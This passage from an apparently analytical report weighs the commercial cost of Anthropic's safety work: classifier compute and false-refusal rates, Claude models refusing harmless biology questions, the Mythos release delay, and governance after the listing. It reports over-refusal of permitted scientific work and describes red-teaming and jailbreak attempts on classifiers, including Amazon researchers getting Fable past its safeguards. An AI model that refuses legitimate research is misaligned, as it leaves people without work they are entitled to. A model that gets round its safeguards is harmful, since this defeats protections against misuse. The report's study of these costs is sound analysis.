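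This is a real sacrifice, since these people could have been making the next model more capable. But it doesn't show how many employees were already working on safety, so the total could be 5% of the company or 30%.

Anthropic's reported costs already include its safety spending, so the second quarter shows that it could do the testing it did and still make an operating profit. The profit doesn't show that the testing was expensive, because Anthropic may have spent little on it.

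Safety spending could have made the difference between profit and loss in the third quarter only if it exceeded about 3% of operating costs. If it was a hypothetical 1% of those costs, it came to about $175 million, and Anthropic would have made a loss even without it. If it was a hypothetical 10%, it came to $1.75 billion, and without it the company would have made a profit of about $1.2 billion, assuming that no customers left as a result.

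Without a total for safety spending, nobody outside the company can say whether it has kept pace with revenue, or whether Anthropic spends more than OpenAI or Google. It is also unclear what a smaller developer could afford. Testing a new model for dangerous abilities costs about the same whether a thousand companies buy it or a million. That cost is a much smaller share of revenue for a developer that takes in $17 billion a quarter than for one that takes in $500 million a year.

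### What explains the growth

Safety testing helped pay for itself only if it won or kept customers. At least four explanations fit Anthropic's growth, and more than one could be true.

One possible explanation for Anthropic's growth is that its models are good, especially at coding. The slowdown in the third quarter gives this some support. Mowshowitz blames it mostly on a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with those of OpenAI and others. People disliked three versions of Opus, one of Anthropic's model lines, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. If buyers had come mainly for the testing, a run of less popular models should have mattered less. However, Mowshowitz also mentions problems with data retention in Fable, another Anthropic model, and a possible seasonal dip, and we can't separate these causes using one slow quarter.

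Another is Anthropic's early focus on businesses. Its net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, according to Rijo, which means that existing customers were spending around nine times as much as the same group had a year earlier. Much of the growth therefore came from companies that had already chosen Claude and then found more uses for it. Trust may have helped to win these customers, but their increased spending probably owes more to how useful they found the product.

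Anthropic's sales channels may also have helped. Nolan reports that nearly half of its revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A company that already buys computing from one of them can add Claude without finding a new supplier. This advantage has little to do with safety, and relying on these marketplaces makes Anthropic dependent on competitors. Its five largest customers also accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year.

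Anthropic's growth would best support Amodei's argument if it came mainly from regulated industries trusting the company. Banks, insurers and hospitals answer to regulators for what their software does, so they have good reason to pay for a supplier that tests thoroughly and publishes the results. If their trust were the main cause of the growth, sales to them should have risen faster than sales to software firms, which can tolerate more mistakes. Anthropic's counts of customers by size cannot show whether this happened.

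Giving buyers a list of reasons to choose from would reveal little, because most purchasing managers would probably tick "security and trust" whatever they bought. It would be more useful to ask them what they would have done if Claude had been slightly worse at their tasks but safer, or slightly better but less well tested.

Comparing Anthropic's revenue and losses with OpenAI's would not settle the matter either. OpenAI has a much larger consumer business, and a difference in growth could come from that, from computing contracts or from which company had the better model that quarter. The comparison would be more useful for the narrower question of whether Anthropic's caution has made it uncompetitive. Mowshowitz says Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI in the third quarter, but Anthropic's revenue still grew by nearly half.

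Stricter enforcement of usage policies could also reduce revenue. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its policies. Applied to the first nine months, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Not all of these customers were necessarily dangerous, because a usage policy can forbid many things. But if Anthropic had caught every violation immediately, it would have given up this revenue, which is more than the operating profit of its best quarter.

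### Is safety also a business strategy?

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter *Stratechery*, argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026) that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively, and even to challenge the US government. On this view, the belief is commercially powerful because it is real. A company that sees itself as the responsible one can regard its own success as good for the world.

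His argument starts from the industry's economics. Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars building leading models. Other developers, mainly in China, then train cheaper models on those models' outputs (distillation). If models become interchangeable, most of the profit will go to whoever deals directly with users. A developer therefore has strong commercial reasons to restrict access to its best model and keep would-be competitors away from it, and a developer worried about safety might do the same.

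Thompson applied this to one of Anthropic's decisions about Fable in June 2026. In a passage that Reece (2026) quotes, he writes that from an analyst's point of view the decision was a tough but reasonable move to shut out potential competitors, while Anthropic's employees and supporters saw it as a safety decision that they regretted but could understand.

This is a useful warning. When caution is also profitable, a cautious decision is weak evidence of which the company puts first. But Thompson's idea is hard to test, because a profitable decision fits it and one can always reinterpret an unprofitable decision as a long-term investment in the company's reputation. Thompson himself accepts that Anthropic may have had good reason to be cautious in releasing Mythos, its model with advanced hacking abilities.

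In February 2026, Amodei admitted that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with profits, according to *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The best evidence about his priorities would be decisions where safety and profit clearly conflicted, and he published a list of such decisions in October.

### Calvin's criticisms and Amodei's nine costly decisions

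On 19 October 2026 Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, criticised how Anthropic had responded to a backlash over its leaked draft of an AI safety bill. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei answered him at length on X two days later.

Calvin asked what kind of company Anthropic really was and gave nine reasons for doubt, which Mowshowitz (2026) sets out alongside the other side's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Four of Calvin's points concern speed. Anthropic has a team designing its own chips, has made deals for $500 billion of computing power, and spends heavily on computing to accelerate AI research, and Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. Two more concern written policies. Anthropic dropped its unilateral promises to slow down or stop, and it added a weaker framework.

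The last three are about politics. Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders came from a misconfiguration, not from misaligned goals, and later retracted the letter. After the White House reached an agreement with AI companies, Anthropic said "you can't do safety from second place". Its draft bill would have overridden significant parts of state law.

Amodei replied that the four points about speed were ordinary business and dated from before his call to slow down. He defended the two policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have done better on the three political points, and took responsibility. He then listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. He thought they far outweighed Calvin's list.

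| Decision | Likely cost to Anthropic | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting California's SB 53 and other state laws | Political goodwill | No |
| Strict safeguards against biological weapons | Computing, and customers who leave | Partly |
| Holding back Mythos | Sales, and part of its lead over rivals | The time, but not easily the money |
| Publishing the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Political goodwill | No |
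| The dispute with the Pentagon | Government contracts | Partly |
| Supporting limits on chip exports | Political goodwill | No |
| Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Customers | Yes, roughly |
| Publishing long risk reports and system cards | Staff time, and material for critics | Partly |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | A smaller stake for other owners | Yes |

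The gift of stock has the clearest price. Anthropic pledged at least 5% of its stock, according to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). That was worth about $88 billion at the company's market value after its first day of trading. But a charitable gift does not by itself make any model safer, and the owners bear the cost rather than the teams that build or test the models.

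Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies costs Anthropic revenue. It could estimate the loss from what such customers used to pay and how fast similar customers elsewhere have grown. Most of the loss is in future sales to one of the world's largest economies. The refusal also helps Anthropic commercially by making distillation harder for Chinese rivals. Supporting chip export controls has a commercial advantage too. It may have lost Anthropic friends, but limits on chips mainly hold back the developers that Thompson expects to undercut American companies.

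The clearest commercial effect of safety work on Mythos was delay. Anthropic had models of this class in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei wrote that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. He also said that rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it. That is a direct sign of lost business, though he gave no figure.

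Only three of the nine items are closely tied to testing models or acting on the results: the biological safeguards, the Mythos delay and the reports. The others are political positions, decisions about which customers to serve, and a donation. The list is therefore better evidence that Anthropic will sometimes make sacrifices for its principles than that a company can test intensively and still make a profit.

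Mowshowitz, who has often criticised the company, agrees that these decisions came at substantial cost and doesn't think any of them was a hidden scheme. But he thinks Anthropic was forced into several of them by other considerations that weren't obvious to the public. A forced decision may have been just as expensive, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do if it were free to choose.

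The accounts show that revenue rose twelvefold over roughly the same period as the nine decisions, so together the decisions did not stop Anthropic from growing extremely fast. Without them, it might have grown even faster, or it might have run out of computing power sooner.

### Who controls the company after its listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Critics have warned that public shareholders will now push the company to put profit first.

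Public shareholders will find it hard to do so by voting, because of the powers of the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that the founders get their 50.1% of the votes from a single share held by the seven co-founders' company. The public can buy only Class A stock, which has one vote per share. Business partners mainly hold stock with almost no votes, and other employees can vote on a few matters.

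Even if every public shareholder wanted a board that would cut safety testing, they could not elect one. The trust chooses the majority of directors, and in the vote for the others, the founders' one share carries more votes than all the public shares combined.

The legal duty to balance profit against the public interest also protects the company's managers. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Twitter in 2022. Elon Musk offered so much more than advisers thought the company was worth that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they believed he was the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation is meant to avoid that situation. Anthropic also told investors before they bought shares that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human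 extinction*), so shareholders who later lose money because of a safety decision will find it harder to claim they weren't warned.

But under the same arrangements, nobody outside the company can insist on more testing. The experts Ortutay interviewed say Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society. The trust may be a weaker check than it looks. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) cites Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, who told *The Verge* that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day decisions. It also cites Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, who says the founders and the trust hold the real power, so outsiders can only decide whether to trust them.

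Mowshowitz found in the prospectus that the founders can also defeat the trust if they have the employees' support. He expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, with the trust taking over only once enough of them have left. He considers the trust a good governance body, but not one that specialises in AI safety.

Shareholders can still influence the founders through the share price, without winning a vote. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, so a falling price makes staff harder to keep, and a company with $895 billion of commitments may need to raise money from investors again. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) pointed out that some investors may pay less for the stock because of the public benefit duty. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their personal motive to maximise the price, but the company still needs money.

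Employees may push the other way. Anthropic warned investors that staff who joined for the mission could lose morale or leave if they came to think the company wasn't living up to it. That risk gives management a financial reason to keep testing. But it depends on Anthropic hiring people who care about the mission, and former employees told Nolan that the company has at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it has grown.

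Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should ask whether the people with authority to pause a release would keep that authority after a missed revenue target. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

A mild version of that test came 11 days after the listing, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He said the delay could last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. This counts against the view that investors punish caution, but it is weak evidence that they reward it. The price had been volatile since the listing, and traders may have been reacting to weekend rumours,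 which Anthropic has not confirmed, that its AI had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The delay also hadn't yet lost the company any customers or slowed its growth in any quarter.

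## The running cost of safeguards against biological weapons

Amodei counts strict safeguards against biological weapons among Anthropic's costly decisions, and the company has measured part of their cost. The extra computing is now cheap. The bigger problem is that the safeguards block harmless questions, which mostly affects biologists.

### Why Anthropic switched them on

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with what it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required them unless Anthropic could show that a model was well below a certain threshold. A model reaches that threshold when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

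Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but the model did clearly better than its predecessor on related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. The company said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it could no longer rule out the need for the protections, and that it wanted practice with them before they became essential. It said it might remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

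Some of the protections guard the model's weights against theft. The others limit what users can get from the model, and at first they covered only biological weapons. They rely mainly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and the answer as the model writes it, and stop the answer if they detect dangerous content. Anthropic writes a list, called a constitution, of what to allow and what to block. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but blocks recipes for mustard gas. AI models then use the list to generate many sample conversations, and the classifiers learn from those. The aim is to prevent detailed help over many steps, not to hide single facts that anyone can look up.

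### Computing and refusals

The first prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that an improved version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the share of ordinary traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant according to Anthropic's summary of the research, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

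Anthropic then split the screening into two stages. The first checks the model's internal calculations on all traffic, using very little computing, and the second applies a more careful classifier only to what the first finds suspicious. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a December 2025 trial, the system ran in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that applying the system to Claude Opus 4 would require roughly 1% more computing.

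Suppose a service handles one million requests and spends one cent of computing on each, or $10,000 in total. The two versions would add the following:

| | Early 2025 version | December 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Extra computing bill | $2,370 | About $100 |
| Extra refusals | 3,800 | 500 |

In the newer version, the cheap check would send about 55,000 requests to the second classifier, which would refuse 500 of them. Some of those might be dangerous, so the number of harmless requests refused could be below 500.

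Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, but the two-stage design probably explains little of it. Cunningham and colleagues also measured a later build of the old design, which refused only 0.073% of requests. The new design mainly reduced the extra computing required, to 3.5% of what the old one needed. Testers also found serious weaknesses in it about a quarter as often per attempt.

This is good evidence for Amodei's 2025 forecast that blocking a narrow range of dangerous tasks wouldn't hurt a model commercially. An overhead of 23.7% would matter to any company whose main expense is computing, but 1% hardly would. In 2026, however, Anthropic began blocking a much wider range of tasks.

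### Why averages understate the cost

False refusals affect some customers more than others. Suppose that 10,000 of the million requests come from biologists, and that all 500 refusals in the newer version fall on them. Then 5% of their requests would be refused, and a biologist who asks 20 questions a day would be refused about once a day.

Refusal rates can be far higher than this in specialist work. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on screening biological sequences for hazards:

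| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins as Sonnet 5 but made about a sixth as many false refusals, so a developer can be cautious about toxins without turning away so much harmless work. But telling toxins from harmless sequences is harder than most biology questions because the two can look alike. The refusals may come from the models' own training rather than from separate classifiers.

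The widest restrictions came with Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic chose to block almost all biology requests at launch and pass them to a less capable model. Its tests had shown that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could give a would-be attacker help unavailable elsewhere. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic explained that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

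Anthropic avoided delaying the model for all its customers by giving some of them a worse product. This probably cost it less than a long delay, since most customers don't ask about biology and a delay would have helped rivals compete for all of them. A strict safeguard can therefore have commercial benefits, as this one did by letting Anthropic start selling the model earlier.

In Anthropic's early data, the safeguards redirected requests to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live*. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% in the earlier trial, because a session can contain many requests, the figure isn't limited to biology, and redirected customers still get an answer.

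Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that over-blocking became a running joke and that some users reported sessions stopping halfway through a task. In August Anthropic rewrote the rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. In its own testing, these changes cut redirected biology requests by about 85%. People could ask Fable 5 about their symptoms or lab results with far fewer interruptions. But requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

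That is a large market to give up, even temporarily. Anthropic believes that AI's greatest opportunity to benefit the world is in biology and medicine. *Made with Fable 5.1*, its September announcement of the next version, describes how Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for approved users, designed proteins to attach to 12 chosen targets. Nearly half of the designs worked in laboratory tests, compared with a typical 10–15%. Drug companies without special access can't buy that ability.

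### Complaints and exemptions

In September 2026 the researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several AI models how a soap-like substance breaks open human cells in medical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, as did four open-weight models, which anyone can download. Quick, a molecular biologist who wrote the question, scored Opus 5's answer at 75%. The best answers from two of the open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 85%. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents, compared with $2.15 for Opus 5's.

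*Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) concluded that anyone whose field Anthropic's classifiers treat as risky will need a backup model. It also found Claude erratic. In a single week, an Opus model refused a question about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. This is one question graded by one expert, so it is weak evidence of how often such refusals happen. But Opus 5.5's refusal came with a notice explaining that the model had stronger safeguards because it was more capable, which suggests that the problem can return with each new model.

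Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of safeguard interventions. Perla's business benefits when customers use several models, but his account fits what the biologists found. Both support Amodei's statement that Anthropic loses business by being strict, though neither shows a rival using that strictness as a selling point, as he said rivals sometimes do.

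The losses didn't stop Anthropic's revenue from rising fast in the third quarter of 2026, when Fable 5's strictest biology rules were in force for the first five weeks. This growth doesn't show that biologists stayed, because they may be a small share of Anthropic's customers.

Anthropic tries to keep them through exemptions. Since May 2025 it has been able to relax some classifier rules for organisations it already knows, after checking their legitimacy, security and record of following its usage policy. It continues to monitor them. In 2026 it set up the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government, and initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations. It also told applicants for its rare-disease research grants that they might qualify for exemptions.

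Exemptions from these safeguards recover some of the lost business, but someone has to vet the applicants, and an established institution will find the checks easier than a student or a small foreign laboratory. Safety also then depends on how well the vetting is done.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, many of them poorly. A later review found no clearly concerning misuse. The 1% overhead doesn't include the staff time needed to find such gaps or to check that the classifiers are running everywhere they should.

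The benefits are harder to price than the costs. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have helped develop biological weapons. Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that the company blocked these conversations voluntarily. Nobody can say whether any of them would have led to harm.

### Whether rivals did the same

OpenAI introduced similar safeguards at about the same time. In April 2025, a month before Anthropic activated ASL-3, it added a monitor for biological and chemical threats to its o3 and o4-mini models. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer, with stronger biological protections. OpenAI treated the model as having crossed the danger threshold in its own safety framework, though it had no definitive evidence of this. In August Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached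 an early-warning level for help with biological weapons.

Both companies justified their decisions with their own frameworks and test results, not with Anthropic's example or a legal requirement, and California had not yet enacted SB 53. The simplest explanation is that several developers' models reached a similar level of ability within a few months, and their frameworks called for a similar response. Anthropic may still have influenced them indirectly, since it was the first to publish such a framework and had described its classifiers in January. But OpenAI's monitor was running before ASL-3 took effect, so OpenAI can't simply have copied Anthropic's decision in May.

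Anthropic may have drawn on OpenAI's technical ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's two-stage system, whose first stage quickly determines whether a conversation is about biology, while Anthropic's first stage looks for attempts to get past the safeguards. But screening everything cheaply and examining only suspicious cases is a common engineering method, so the companies could have arrived at it separately.

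OpenAI's customers face some of the same obstacles. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers" and offers vetted institutions a less restricted service. This suggests that safeguards impose costs on OpenAI as well as Anthropic, although OpenAI could still win customers by refusing less often.

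Open-weight models are a harder problem. The four models that answered Constantinides and Quick were asked a harmless question, and they may well refuse dangerous requests. But a developer that publishes a model's weights can't force everyone who downloads them to run a separate classifier. If such models become good enough at dangerous biology, an attacker can use one, and Anthropic's safeguards will still inconvenience honest biologists but prevent less harm.

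In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic currently promises to maintain or improve these protections whatever other companies do, though it won't promise to follow all its recommendations for the industry if others don't. The protections use little computing power, which makes the promise easier to keep.

### Faster testing of the classifiers

Testing whether people can get past the classifiers has taken a lot of human work, including about 1,700 hours of attempts on the December 2025 system. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find serious weaknesses, and in February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method by January 2027 that could match all of them combined.

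It reports in *Previous goals* (2026) that it reached the goal on 6 October 2026. Its automated system tried eight test questions against each of three generations of biological weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human submissions in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human programmes had taken weeks to months.

If checking a new classifier takes two days instead of several weeks, a developer has less need to choose between releasing late and blocking a whole subject. However, Anthropic judged the result by its own criteria, and the announcement doesn't include how much computing the system used, so the time saved is clearer than the money saved. Automation also covers only part of the work, since Anthropic still needed several weeks and advice from human experts to decide which biology questions Fable 5 should answer.

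## Two delayed releases, the first Claude in 2022 and Mythos in 2026

A developer loses some customers when it blocks some requests, but holding back a whole model means it can't sell that model to anyone and gives rivals time to catch up. Anthropic has held back a model twice. The first delay didn't prevent the race Amodei feared. The second gave software makers time to fix serious flaws, and Anthropic could clearly afford it, but it probably used up a good part of the company's lead.

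### The first Claude

Anthropic, then a startup of about 50 people, trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. In an early statement of its views on AI safety, Anthropic wrote that it had decided to use the model for safety research rather than release it. Amodei worried that a release would set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, according to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile in *Time*.

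OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The race had begun by then, so the last three or four months of the delay could not have helped prevent it.

The earlier months may not have helped much either. Inside Retail, a trade publication, reports from unnamed sources that OpenAI had at one point considered launching its chatbot in March 2023, alongside its GPT-4 model. In mid-November 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, heard rumours of Anthropic's project and told staff to prepare a chatbot as quickly as possible. If this is right, Anthropic held its model back to avoid a race, but rumours of the project helped to start one about four months early. When a company holds a model back privately, a rival may hear about the model but not about the decision to wait.

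Perrigo thinks the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. In a 2026 podcast reported by NDTV, Amodei called it "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI, though he thought the world had gained a few months. Nobody can check these estimates. A company of 50 people might have struggled to serve millions of users, and OpenAI could have responded with ChatGPT within weeks. But Perrigo also found that many people in AI safety saw the decision as a sign that Anthropic put safety before money, a reputation that helps with recruitment.

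No large rival held back a chatbot in response, and an example known mainly through rumour would have been hard to follow. Amodei compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, which both firms face in the long-delay example. He told Perrigo that he suspected the decision was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

### What testing found in Mythos

The first early version of Mythos was ready for use inside Anthropic on 24 February 2026. Before giving it to staff widely, the company spent 24 hours checking the model's alignment, in case it damaged internal systems. Anthropic had never done this before, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model. News of the model leaked in March, and Anthropic announced it on 7 April as Claude Mythos Preview.

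Anthropic's tests of Mythos showed a large jump in hacking ability. The model found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance, and often worked out how an attacker could use them. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting it.

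The same skill is useful for defence, because the owner of a program can fix a flaw once someone finds it. Anthropic therefore gave the model to organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse. In June, Anthropic began adding about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

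Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company to hold Mythos back from general release, according to a footnote in the system card. The company's assessment under the policy had found that catastrophic risks remained low. So one of its most expensive precautions of 2026 came from its managers' judgement. That reflects well on them, but it also means that a rival could have adopted the whole policy and still released a model like Mythos to everyone in April.

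### The safeguards Anthropic waited for

Anthropic wanted classifiers that could recognise and stop dangerous hacking requests, as its biology classifiers do for requests about biological weapons. It planned to test them first on a less capable Opus model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026), published on 22 May, said that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough for models like Mythos.

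Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public 18 days later. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to vetted partners. Fable's classifiers block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find security flaws in a program. They also block many requests that are probably innocent, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers should then only get answers that are unlikely to do harm. The less capable Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead.

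Anthropic also began keeping business customers' traffic with these models for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests. It acknowledged that this had "real costs" with customers.

Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. They found none, but the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic reported both results at the launch and said that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible.

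Eighteen days is a short time to go from inadequate safeguards to adequate ones. Anthropic had also filed confidential paperwork for its share listing just over a week before the launch (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Dianne Na Penn, who runs product management for Anthropic's research teams, told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to" greater confidence in the safeguards. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before the launch, and in May it already expected a general release "in the near future". But a company in a hurry would do the same, and no public evidence settles how much the listing affected the timing.

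### What the Mythos delay cost

Fifteen weeks passed between the first internal version and Fable's release, but some of that time went to the testing and finishing that every new model needs before it goes on sale. By 7 April, Anthropic had tested a final version, given it to partners and published its system card. It could presumably have started selling the model to everyone then, so a better estimate of the safety delay is the nine weeks from 7 April to 9 June.

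Even those nine weeks may not have been entirely due to caution. Mythos Preview was expensive. Once their free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it wrote, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable. Anthropic was also short of computing power, and initially planned to include Fable in its subscriptions for only two weeks. A general release in April would have reached fewer buyers at the higher price, and Anthropic might not have been able to serve them all.

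At its average rate for the second quarter, Anthropic took in about $8 billion during the nine weeks. If selling Mythos to everyone would have raised that by 1%, the delay cost about $80 million in revenue. A 10% increase would have been about $800 million, which is close to the company's operating profit for the quarter. Both percentages are hypothetical, and the extra sales would have required more computing.

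Amodei himself measured the effect of delay by the lead Anthropic lost, and one comparison supports him. Constantin notes that in October Anthropic described GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, as nearly matching Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was seven to eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos, and for almost half of that time ordinary customers couldn't buy a model of its class. The comparison covers only one skill, though, and Anthropic's closest American rivals were probably less far behind.

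Anthropic's revenue more than doubled from the first quarter to the second, although Mythos was not yet on general sale for most of that period. Its older models kept revenue growing, so the company could afford to wait. Growth might still have been faster with Mythos on sale, and a company that gives up part of its lead may not notice the loss until its rivals release something better. An earlier release would have given Anthropic more time with the best product before its growth slowed in the third quarter, though nobody can say how many customers would have stayed afterwards.

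The delay also hurt Anthropic less than if it had stopped using the model altogether, because its staff had been working with Mythos since February. In June the company disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Other developers can therefore copy this kind of delay more easily than a halt in development, but it does little to address worries about the pace of AI.

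### Was the warning marketing?

Ben Thompson has some sympathy for people who see Anthropic's warnings as scaremongering to sell its products. The company was selling a version of Mythos two months after describing it as too dangerous for the public. OpenAI had also initially withheld its GPT-2 language model as a precaution in 2019, when Amodei worked there, and that model turned out to be harmless.

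Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos* that the two cases differ. OpenAI had a general worry about what people might do with large amounts of machine-written text, while Anthropic had a list of specific flaws. Releasing Mythos to "anyone with a credit card" would have given attackers ways into almost all the world's software.

Results from two outside organisations support him, and neither had an obvious reason to help Anthropic advertise. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The UK institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of its multi-step simulated attacks.

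Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, also checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos had reported in open-source software and rated as serious. They confirmed that 1,587 (91%) were real but agreed that only 1,094 (62%) were serious.

The nine-week delay did less good than the number of discoveries suggests, because it helped only as far as people could fix the flaws in that time. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had fixed 75 of them. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic expected many more fixes soon, and some fixes may have gone uncounted.

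A warning can also be true and good for business. Anthropic's announcement advertised the model to every large company whose security team would want it, and that spring Anthropic began selling a tool that scans customers' code for flaws. Hacking ability is unusual because a worrying test result also shows that the product is powerful. A developer that finds its model lying to users gets no such benefit from publishing the result. Anthropic's openness about Mythos is therefore weaker evidence of candour than publishing embarrassing findings would be.

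If the aim was publicity, some of it was unwelcome. Axios reports that the April announcement prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. Two months later, the government used that role against Anthropic.

### The June export order

On 12 June, three days after Fable's launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models available. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the shutdown "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for developers.

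The government's letter cited national security but didn't specify the concern. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how an attacker could use one. Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies much of its computing power and was a launch partner in Project Glasswing.

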